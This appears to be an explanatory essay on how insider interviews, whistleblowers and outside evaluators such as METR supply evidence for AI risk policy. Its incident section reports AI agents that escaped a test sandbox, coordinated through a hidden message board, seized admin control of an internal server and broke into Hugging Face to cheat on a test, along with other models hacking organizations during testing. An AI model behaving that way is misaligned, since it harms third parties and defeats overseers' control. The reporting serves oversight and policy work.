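# Lab whistleblowers and executive interviews as evidence for AI risk policy

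## What AI companies know that outsiders do not

*Frontier developers* are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time, and they hold most of the facts about how dangerous those models are. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Legislators who want to regulate these companies, and the researchers who advise them, depend heavily on *insiders*, meaning the companies' current or former employees, executives, board members and contractors. Some insiders speak with the company's approval, some speak in confidence, and a few go to a regulator or a newspaper against its wishes.

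Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model once it is on sale, because anyone can test it, but they have very little information before then. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of what the public knows about developers' practices comes from what developers choose to disclose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that governments lack basic information about how AI companies use their own systems. It contrasts these companies with drug companies, which must give the US regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing.

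### What stays inside

AI companies know about models they have not released. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and some models never go on sale. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former staff of frontier developers. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the models best at coding and research for their own use. The main reasons interviewees gave were that releasing a model helps competitors and that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. Opinion was more divided on whether companies would release a model that could speed up AI research itself. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it and a fifth expected them to sell it.

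Outsiders also mostly cannot tell how a company uses its models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that developers should answer, including how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how many employees can use unreleased models and for what. Companies volunteer some information. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from a model called Mythos Preview. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) described internal use as wholly ungoverned, but California's SB 53, signed that September, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. Charnock and colleagues point out, however, that neither SB 53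 nor the European Union's code of practice for AI developers specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose.

Companies also hold training records, which log what a model did during training and often include its *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Outsiders also find it hard to judge a company's security practice from its published policy. David Rein of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

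Outsiders do not learn about near misses, failures that stopped short of serious harm, unless someone reports them. They also cannot tell from a company's official position where its staff disagree. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how soon AI might automate AI research, and about whether governments should set "red lines" that trigger a response when a developer crosses them.

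### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that use software tools and act over many steps without supervision) escaped from a sealed test environment onto the internet during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The report and the two companies' earlier notices show fairly precisely who knew what, and when.

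| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | On-call staff |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the crash of an internal software store; responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders |
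| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not whose AI was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public, now including the alert of 27 June |

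OpenAI's staff got their first alert 24 days before the public learned whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and two months before the full account appeared. A team at the company had seen related behaviour a month before that alert.

Different people at OpenAI knew different pieces in June, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company as a whole knew. The company's report states that the message board, and the significance of agents communicating with each other, were not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Tests resumed on 7 July. If a journalist had asked an executive that week whether the company's agents were coordinating without its knowledge, the executive could have said no in good faith. Anyone who gathers insider evidence has to ask what a person was in a position to know, as well as whether that person is honest.

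The public account also changed as more details came out. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could not name the model behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI (2026) took responsibility and described one of the models as "pre-release", then explained on 28 July that this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Neither OpenAI's original post nor its July updates mentioned the May observations or the June alert. OpenAI staff described the May activity at a security conference on 5 August. The June alert was the new information in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarised the technical report. Some of this delay is normal in a careful investigation, since OpenAI was still reconstructing events. However, Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on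 Hugging Face* noted that the report left out the prompt, the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents.

The public learned of the July break-in partly because it had a victim with its own security team. The June takeover of OpenAI's internal software store had no outside victim to announce it. Outsiders also could not have made a discovery that OpenAI itself made only after the incident, when it searched its training records. Over one of the training runs behind the main model, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they were not supposed to use, and the training process had sometimes rewarded them for it.

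Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic discovered only by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The break-ins dated from April and had gone unidentified for months, according to McCann (2026), in *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that an internal research model was among those involved. Meta acknowledged a similar case in August, involving "one of its models". Its statement did not name the model or say that it had altered the victim's internal systems. Those details came from unnamed sources who spoke to the news site The Information, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026).

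### Five kinds of evidence

Insider evidence comes in five kinds, which differ in who controls what is said and what the speaker stands to lose. Both affect how much readers should trust the evidence.

In an **on-the-record interview**, an executive answers questions under their own name, usually after communications staff and lawyers have settled what to say. The interviewer chooses the questions, but the executive can decline to answer any of them. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, its president, Greg Brockman, sidestepped journalists' questions about it because the company was still investigating. Executives who keep to the company's position take little personal risk. The risk they do take is that a later document can contradict what they said, and a prosecutor or a shareholder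 can quote it. They therefore have a reason to avoid outright falsehoods and a stronger reason to stay vague.

In a **confidential interview**, a researcher or journalist talks to employees and promises not to name them. Management has no say over the text, but employees choose what to tell, and most will hold back because they have signed a *non-disclosure agreement*, a contract not to reveal confidential information. The researcher normally decides what to print, though Field and colleagues let participants review their quotations before publication. They also made participants anonymous by default and let them skip questions. Interviewees still risk being recognised by colleagues or managers. The main problem for the reader is *selection bias*, the error that arises because the people who agree to talk differ from those who do not. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 accepted,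 about one in seven. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Their count of 17 out of 25 is good evidence that the expectation is common among people who think about the subject, but it is not an estimate of what a company's staff believe.

A developer may agree to give access to an *outside evaluator*, an independent organisation that assesses the developer's models or its handling of risk. The evaluator may test models, read documents and question staff. Where it cannot check something directly, it may ask the company for an *assurance*, a written statement of fact. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The most extensive form is *employee-like access*,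 which means access to systems, documents and staff similar to an employee's, but evaluators usually get much less.

The company sets the terms of the evaluation and commonly keeps a *redaction right*, a contractual right to remove non-public information from the evaluator's report. OpenAI kept this right when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the July incident on its premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Employees risk little by answering an evaluator's questions with their manager's approval, but the evaluator risks not being invited back.

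An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack, shows both the value and the limits of this kind of access. METR (2026) published it on 26 June, after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had reviewed and approved it. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions. It also wrote that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. METR listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal deployments as one reassuring sign. On the day the evaluation was published, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of OpenAI's software store. The next day, on-call staff saw the alert and let the test continue. METR's observation may have been accurate for the parts of the company it was shown. OpenAI later explained that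 its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work and had given less attention to research workloads such as these tests.

**Whistleblower reports.** A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the company, without being asked to by management. The whistleblower chooses what to reveal, and the recipient, such as a compliance office, regulator or journalist, decides what to do with it. Whistleblowers risk *retaliation*, which is punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of equity. A *protected disclosure* is a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate, and many reports do not qualify. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (late 2025) observed that OpenAI could dismiss most of its staff at will, that a dismissed employee might lose large future payouts, and that the company's internal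 reporting channel ran through its own legal team. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that reporting programmes work better when they offer protection, anonymity and a financial reward.

Transformer also argued that whistleblowing is probably the only way for outsiders to find out whether companies keep their voluntary safety promises. The weeks after 27 June give that claim some support, since outsiders' best chance of hearing about the agents' behaviour before Hugging Face's notice was an employee speaking without permission. But employees might not have come forward, because the on-call staff who handled the alert had judged that the test could go on, and people rarely blow the whistle on something they do not regard as an emergency.

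Some insiders resign and explain why in public, and others testify before a court or a legislature. Someone who resigns has full control over what their statement includes and leaves out. A witness has less control, because the questioner picks the subjects and lying under oath is a crime. Both give up anonymity and risk their future in the industry. The same person can report a problem internally, resign over it and testify a year later, and each statement then needs to be judged by the conditions under which they made it.

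People who leave a company are not always free to talk about it. On leaving, they may sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract not to criticise the company even on the basis of public facts. Other clauses can have a similar effect. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a book about the company, its parent Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book. Transformer describes her on stage in London in 2025, sealing her lips and gesturing to her fellow speaker to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

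## Planning and conducting interviews with executives and staff

Interviews are the easiest of the five kinds of evidence for an outsider to start collecting, because they require neither a contract with the company nor an employee who has already decided to blow the whistle. But vague questions, a list of contacts who all know each other, or imprecise promises of anonymity do early damage that is hard to undo.

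### Fixing the question and choosing whom to ask

It is better to ask about a procedure or an event than to ask whether the company takes safety seriously, because every employee has an answer to that question that nobody can check. For example, an interviewer could ask who can halt a test at night, and what that person did the last time a monitoring tool raised an alert. In early July 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff could have answered that in detail, but its executives probably could not.

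A study by RAND, a US policy research organisation, is useful to anyone planning interviews because its appendix contains the interview questions. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how the US government could help AI companies protect their models, focusing on which security measures companies find hardest and what the government could offer that they cannot get elsewhere. Between January and March 2025, they interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, using one list of questions for officials and another for industry and security experts. They asked industry staff which of five security levels their companies had reached. Earlier RAND work had defined these levels for protecting a model's *weights*, the numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. A shared scale makes the answers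 easier to compare, because companies may mean different things by "strong security".

The team drew ideas from the interviews about where government and companies could cooperate, then searched the literature for precedents. It settled on three areas: security standards, the sharing of intelligence and other information, and technical expertise, such as government teams that attack a company's systems to test them. However, the interviewers had already named technical assistance, intelligence-sharing and technical standards in their prompts as examples of government help. Interviewees may well have wanted these things anyway, but a reader cannot tell whether they would have raised them unprompted. An interviewer can avoid this problem by asking the open question and noting the answer before giving examples.

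RAND also had trouble reaching the right people. Some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration, and few interviewees were current employees of AI companies. Mitch and colleagues write that former employees have described a lax approach to safety and security, but they cite a Time article about interviews by another organisation, Gladstone AI. Their study is better evidence of what specialists think companies need than of what happens inside any one company.

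It helps to decide which jobs the question requires before choosing people to interview. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses reviews in which an independent outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, its published plan for managing severe risks. The paper distinguishes interviews with senior executives, who explain how the company means to govern itself, from interviews with "process owners", who run a particular procedure, and other staff, who know how the procedure works in daily practice. For the question about alerts, an interviewer would ask an executive which people have the authority to stop a test, the head of incident response what the written procedure requires, and an on-call engineer what happened last time. Process owners are easy to overlook because they are not prominent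 and are unlikely to volunteer.

### What executives and staff can each answer

Executives know the reasons for decisions that involve several parts of the company. An engineer may know that a release slipped by three weeks without knowing whether a safety test, a shortage of computing power or a big customer caused the delay. Executives also know about the board, the budget, contracts and contacts with governments.

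*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and summarises an October 2026 exchange in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length to a critic, Nathan Calvin. One of Calvin's nine grievances was that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, an explanation that only senior management could give with authority. He granted that the company could have handled three other matters better, including a letter to Congress about its models' break-ins. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money and improved safety, and judged that these "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

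The admissions are fairly strong evidence, because Amodei had no reason to invent them. His judgment of the two lists is weaker evidence, because he chose what went on one of them. An interviewer could have pressed him on flexibility by asking which decision the old commitment would have blocked.

Executives also rarely speak to a single audience, because what they tell a researcher may reach investors, regulators and people they hope to hire. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls telling one of the company's co-founders, while deciding whether to take a job there, that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder answered that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that he spoke to them regularly and had their trust. Vendrov writes that he decided to join at that moment. The co-founder was well placed to know about such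 contacts, but he was also trying to recruit Vendrov, who had an offer from OpenAI and, as a junior hire, no way to check the claim.

Management can also answer in writing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, sends developers a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, which grades their safety practices. Every company gets the same questions, so readers can compare the answers and see which ones did not reply. But lawyers and communications staff have time to polish each answer, and nobody can ask a follow-up question on the spot.

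Staff know how work is done in practice, including whether people read the reviews they sign, which alerts they have learned to ignore, and what gets cut or delayed when a test conflicts with a deadline. They are also good sources on their own work. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, interviewed a handful of AI researchers about their daily work and which parts of it AI might take over. The researchers expected coding and debugging to be among the first. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees broader questions, such as whether companies would keep their best models to themselves. Researchers have less of an advantage in answering that question because management makes the decision.

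Most employees see only a small part of a company. Vendrov warns readers that he was in a junior role for a short time, that Anthropic has many silos, and that he has very little idea what was happening in the company overall. Former employees can often speak more freely than current ones, but their knowledge becomes outdated. Vendrov's memoir, for example, came out in October 2026 but covers October 2022 to May 2023.

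Money affects staff as well as executives. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026. An employee who holds equity has a reason to avoid saying anything that would lower the share price. Other interviewees have a grievance, or work on safety and want a bigger budget. An interviewer can ask what the person owns, why they left, and what they hope the report will achieve.

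Employees may also get their opinions from the same source. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), relaying a Washington Post article, describes how Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". If ten employees there give the same account of AI risk, they may be repeating one opinion rather than confirming it independently. The most useful follow-up question is therefore "How do you know that?", because it separates what people saw from what they read in a memo or heard over lunch.

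### Making contact and agreeing terms

Researchers usually reach an executive through the communications office, which will ask for the questions in advance and may want someone to sit in. They should contact staff through their personal accounts, because an employer can read messages on its own systems. Journalists who cover AI companies make this kind of contact easy. The Information, for example, lists one reporter's number on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In a first message, researchers should say who they are, who pays for the work and where the answers will appear, and should not ask for anything confidential.

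Personal introductions get more replies than cold messages, but they tend to lead to people in the same circle of friends. A researcher who relies on them should ask each interviewee to suggest someone who would disagree.

A lab may also invite a journalist to visit. For *What Is Claude?* in The New Yorker, Lewis-Kraus reported from inside Anthropic, where researchers were examining the neurons of the company's model and running psychology experiments on it. Most floors were closed to outsiders and he had a chaperone, but a member of the alignment-science team still told him candidly that the point of an experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail was to have something to describe to policymakers. Legislators who have heard about that experiment would want to know this, and an executive might not volunteer it in testimony. A guided visit is much weaker evidence about anything the company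 would rather not show, because the company chooses what the visitor sees.

Before the first question, both sides need to agree how the researcher may use the answers. The three usual arrangements are these:

| Terms | What the researcher may publish | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Name, job and words | Whether this person was in a position to know, and what they stood to gain |
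| On background | The words, with an agreed description such as "a security engineer at a frontier developer" | Whether someone with that job could know it |
| Anonymous | The content, credited to "one interviewee" or a similarly broad label | Very little; the reader has to trust the researcher |

Some sources also ask to speak "off the record", which usually means that the researcher publishes nothing but may use the information to decide where to look next. Newsrooms and research groups define these terms differently, so it is safer to write down the agreed meanings. The agreement should also cover whether the researcher may name the employer, who else will see the notes, and whether the source can withdraw. Researchers should not promise absolute secrecy, because a court may order them to hand over their notes. The source has to know the conditions before answering. If an executive says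 "that was on background" after an awkward reply, the researcher can agree to treat it that way but doesn't have to.

### Asking, recording and checking quotations

Good interviews move from open questions to specific ones. "Walk me through the last time you thought a test should stop" prompts interviewees to describe an event, including people and dates that someone else can confirm. They can answer "Were you worried about safety?" by describing only a feeling. It is particularly useful to ask an executive and an engineer the same factual question, because if their answers differ, either one of them is wrong or neither shared the information with the other.

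Memory is unreliable, and Vendrov wrote down very little at the time. He says he gives the gist of conversations, not the exact words. He also explains that emotionally intense moments take up more of the memoir than they should, partly because he remembers them best and partly because describing them does not violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Readers should expect any insider's account to overrepresent emotional moments and underrepresent technical facts in a similar way.

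An audio recording preserves exact wording, but it makes some people less forthcoming and creates a file that can leak. California, where many frontier developers are headquartered, requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. If the source refuses to be recorded, the interviewer should write up the notes the same day and mark which phrases are exact. The interviewer should keep names in a separate file from the notes, linked only by a code. An automatic transcription tool that runs on a frontier developer's servers may send a confidential interview to the company it concerns.

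Letting sources review their quotations, as Field and colleagues did, catches technical errors and reveals identifying details that the researcher could not have recognised. A source who has approved a quotation also cannot easily disown it later. But the review can become a veto, especially when an executive's communications staff do the checking. It helps to agree beforehand that the source may correct facts and remove identifying details, but may not take back an opinion because it now looks unwise. The researcher should send each source only their own quotations, with enough surrounding text to show how the report uses them, and set a deadline.

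### How a detail identifies an anonymous source

Leaving out a name doesn't protect a source if the remaining details fit only one person. Suppose a report quotes "an engineer who joined from Google and was in the meeting about the June alert". Forty of the company's 300 engineers may have come from Google, but if only one of the six people at the meeting did, everyone who attended can identify the source. Management can too, by checking who accepted the invitation. Outside researchers can't see those records, so they tend to forget that they exist.

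What interviewees say can identify them as easily as how the report describes them. If only four people knew about an incident, any accurate account of it narrows the source to those four. An interviewee's phrasing can also reveal the employer, as a mention of a "Vision Quest" would. RAND asked industry staff which outside security products they used, and a full answer could identify the company and help an attacker.

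A researcher should estimate how many people each passage could describe, and ask the source to do the same, since the source knows the size of the team. If the number is small, the usual remedies are to make the description less specific, drop the date, paraphrase, or find a second source or a document so that the fact no longer leads back to one person. Vendrov swapped some pronouns and other personal details, and told readers so. That works for a memoir, but in a policy report, changing a detail that bears on what the person could have known would mislead readers even with a warning.

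Readers need to know a source's job to judge what the source was in a position to know, but the job often identifies them. One compromise is to describe the source's access instead, as in "a person who saw the alert", and to let a colleague or an editor confirm the identity privately.

### Why staff hold back, and what helps

Employees who agree to an interview may still leave things out or change them. Homewood and colleagues call this *self-censorship* and group its causes as psychological, organisational and legal. Employees fear punishment from managers or colleagues, or expect that speaking up will change nothing. They also want to keep their pay, and may share an unspoken understanding that nobody discusses problems with outsiders. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees behaved dishonestly as a group when they stood to share a reward, and note that a model launch or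 a rise in the company's market value is such a reward. Staff also have legal reasons to hold back, such as worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. Loyal employees have a further reason, because if a review shows that the company knew of a possible harm and did not respond, a court could later treat that as evidence of negligence.

The paper's remedies address different parts of the problem:

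- **Anonymous surveys** and reporting systems reduce the fear of punishment and reach many people cheaply. They allow little or no follow-up, and results for a team of five are not anonymous in any useful sense.
- **Private interviews** allow follow-up questions, but employees have to believe in the anonymity. They will not if a manager picks the names and books the room. A reviewer can invite many more people than necessary, for slots of the same length, so that attendance reveals nothing.
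- **Clear statements of legal duties** help people who would like to talk but think their contract forbids more than it does. Management explains what the confidentiality agreement covers and what it expects staff to tell the reviewer. Only the company can give this assurance convincingly. A researcher working without its consent can at most suggest that the employee see a lawyer.

Homewood and colleagues also suggest whistleblower protections, bonuses for compliance and penalties for non-compliance. The penalties might backfire, since someone who would lose money over a breach has a reason to hide it. If employees think speaking up is pointless, the interviewer can at least tell them who will read the findings and when. Most of the research behind these proposals comes from auditing in other industries, so it is uncertain how well they would work in AI companies. The same research gives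 some grounds for optimism, because employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management.

### When the people who talk are not typical

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 200 of them think it is careless about safety. A researcher invites everyone to an interview. Half of the critics agree because they have something they want to say, while a tenth of the other employees agree.

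| | Employees | Agree to talk |
|---|---|---|
| Think the company careless | 200 | 100 |
| Do not think so | 800 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 |

Of the 180 interviewees, 100 (56%) call the company careless, while the true figure is 20%. The error comes from who accepts the invitation, not from lying or too few interviews, so inviting more people would not help.

The bias can also make criticism look rarer than it is. If critics are afraid and only a tenth of them agree to be interviewed, while half of the contented staff do, the researcher hears from 20 critics and 400 others and reports that 5% think the company is careless. Estimates for the same company can therefore be 56% or 5%, depending on who feels safe enough to talk.

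A random sample would correct this if the people in it answered. If the researcher drew 100 staff names at random and all 100 replied, about 20 would call the company careless, and the figure would seldom fall below 12% or rise above 28% by chance. But if the researcher drew 200 names and people agreed to talk at the same rates as before, about 20 of the 40 critics and 16 of the 160 others would take part, and 56% of those interviewed would again call the company careless.

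The response rate shows how far the 56% figure could be from the true share of critics, though it cannot correct the figure. Here 180 of 1,000 employees responded, or 18%. If none of the 820 who did not respond were critics, the true share would be 10%, and if all of them were, it would be 92%. The same arithmetic applies to Field and colleagues' interviews, in which 17 of 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to hold back the best models. Among all 182 people invited, the share who expected this could be anywhere from 9% to 96%.

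The most practical fix is to follow up with a random sample of the people who said nothing. The researcher picks 82 of the 820 and works hard to get an anonymous answer from each. About ten will say that the company is careless, which suggests about 100 critics among all 820. Adding the 100 who had already spoken gives 200 out of 1,000, the correct 20%. Weighting the answers by department is easier but helps less. It corrects for the safety team being more willing to talk than other teams, but not for critics within each team being more willing to talk than their colleagues.

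Sampling matters when a report makes claims about "most staff" or "a majority of researchers". It matters little for evidence about particular events. If one engineer describes an alert that staff ignored, and a log or a second witness confirms the account, the alert happened, even if the engineer is not typical of the staff.

Anthropic's survey of its own staff is a rare example with many responses. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. The company polled staff internally from 9 to 12 August 2026 and received 1,334 responses from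 all departments, which it did not weight. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. US adults had that option, and 12% to 21% chose it, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers, so the 39% is a share of adults who had an opinion.

The finding that staff expect faster progress is fairly robust to selection bias, although the exact 91% is less so. If four in five of the staff had answered, the true figure for all staff would lie between 73% and 93%. If only half had, it would lie between about 45% and 96%, and even that lower limit is above 39%. The survey measures expectations about AI. Staff would have more reason to be careful with their employer's pollsters if asked whether management is reckless.

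Some of the answers can be compared with company records. Among staff, 59% said that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, reported that the company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per representative, and that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. These records support the staff's impression that the gains are real, though output per person is not the same as time saved per task. They also show that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, a burden the survey figure leaves out. Both studies come from Anthropic and share an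 author, and an outsider could repeat the comparison only if the company opened its records.

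## Assessing a company with its agreement

Some companies open their records to an outside evaluator under a contract that sets what the evaluator may see and publish. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its own list of partnerships. The terms have varied a good deal since 2025, even between reports on the same company published sixteen days apart.

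### From assurances to interviews

An evaluator can test a model thoroughly and still misread the results, because the facts needed to interpret a test are often in the company's training records. For example, evaluators read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. The chain of thought is of little use for this if the company has trained the model to keep its reasoning looking innocent, and only the company knows whether it has. The company can fill such gaps by giving the evaluator an assurance about how it trained the model.

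When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. A written assurance about a specific fact is better evidence than a remark in an interview, because a later document can disprove it. But an assurance is only as reliable as its writer's knowledge. In early July 2026, for example, the OpenAI leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about their agents' message board.

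Outsiders also don't know exactly what OpenAI confirmed. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed from the public report on GPT-5: details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that OpenAI received on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. But the wording of an assurance matters a lot. If OpenAI had accidentally trained the model to hide its reasoning, "we did not train the model to hide its reasoning" would be false, but "we did not intend to train the model to hide its reasoning" would be true.

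METR also used interviews in its next big review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The evaluators read internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed key employees, and they agreed with Anthropic's assessment. The interviews also exposed a miscommunication inside the company. A written assurance might well have repeated the mistake, since the person giving it could have believed it.

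The evaluators read Anthropic's draft with and without its redactions, so they could judge whether the missing passages changed the argument. They did something similar in March 2026 for a sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave them five passages it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR has not always agreed with Anthropic. In its February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its own models, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. In May, METR (2026) published that review alongside an updated one that took into account changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public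 report. An appendix lists the differences.

### Four companies in one report

All of these reviews covered particular models or a company's own written case. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each company as a whole, at regular intervals, and combine the results into an industry report. A review that a company commissions before a product launch can miss models that staff already use and that may never go on sale.

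Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information, through questionnaires, about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing.
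3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits after they commented.

METR also used published literature, its own tests of public models, and the results of David Rein's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring, which an Anthropic employee had started separately. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

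The companies controlled the information about themselves, but they did not control the conclusions because none of them had a right to approve the public report. Some earlier contracts had required METR to submit its text for approval. The new terms did not apply to all of METR's later work. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, METR still needed approval of the text from OpenAI's legal and communications teams.

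METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The most serious weakness is probably that a company could leave at any time before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not mention that it had taken part. Since the private reports came before that approval, a company could read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw. A company not listed as a participant, such as xAI, might have refused, dropped out or never received an invitation.

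The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. Anonymity makes the report less useful to a regulator, because a finding about an unnamed company can support a rule for the whole industry but not an inquiry into one firm.

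METR voluntarily made some allowances for the companies because its work depends on good relations with them. It was slow to object to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Cutting such claims is reasonable, but it is unclear whether METR was as strict with weak claims that made a company look good.

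These limits are all likely to make the companies look better than they are, so the report's criticisms of them are stronger evidence than its reassurances.

### Three assessments of Anthropic

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it because its models had come close to the maximum score on its best tests.

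METR responded with three documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered misalignment, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covered automated research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) covered the broader question of how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

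| | Misalignment review (20 October) | Automated research review (5 November) | Acceleration assessment (5 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal version of the Risk Report | The private version of the Risk Report and extensive other non-public data | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics, data on computing power, headcount and AI use, and about 15 staff interviews |
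| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication and redact any part | To redact any non-public information | To redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Conclusion | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold | Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 |

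Anthropic removed nothing from the misalignment review, although it had the most power over that report. It removed most of the best evidence from the acceleration assessment, where it had less power. The misalignment review was short and drew on a single document, so it contained few facts that a competitor could use. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the company became more secretive between October and November. An evaluator with deeper access has more secrets to leave out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been.

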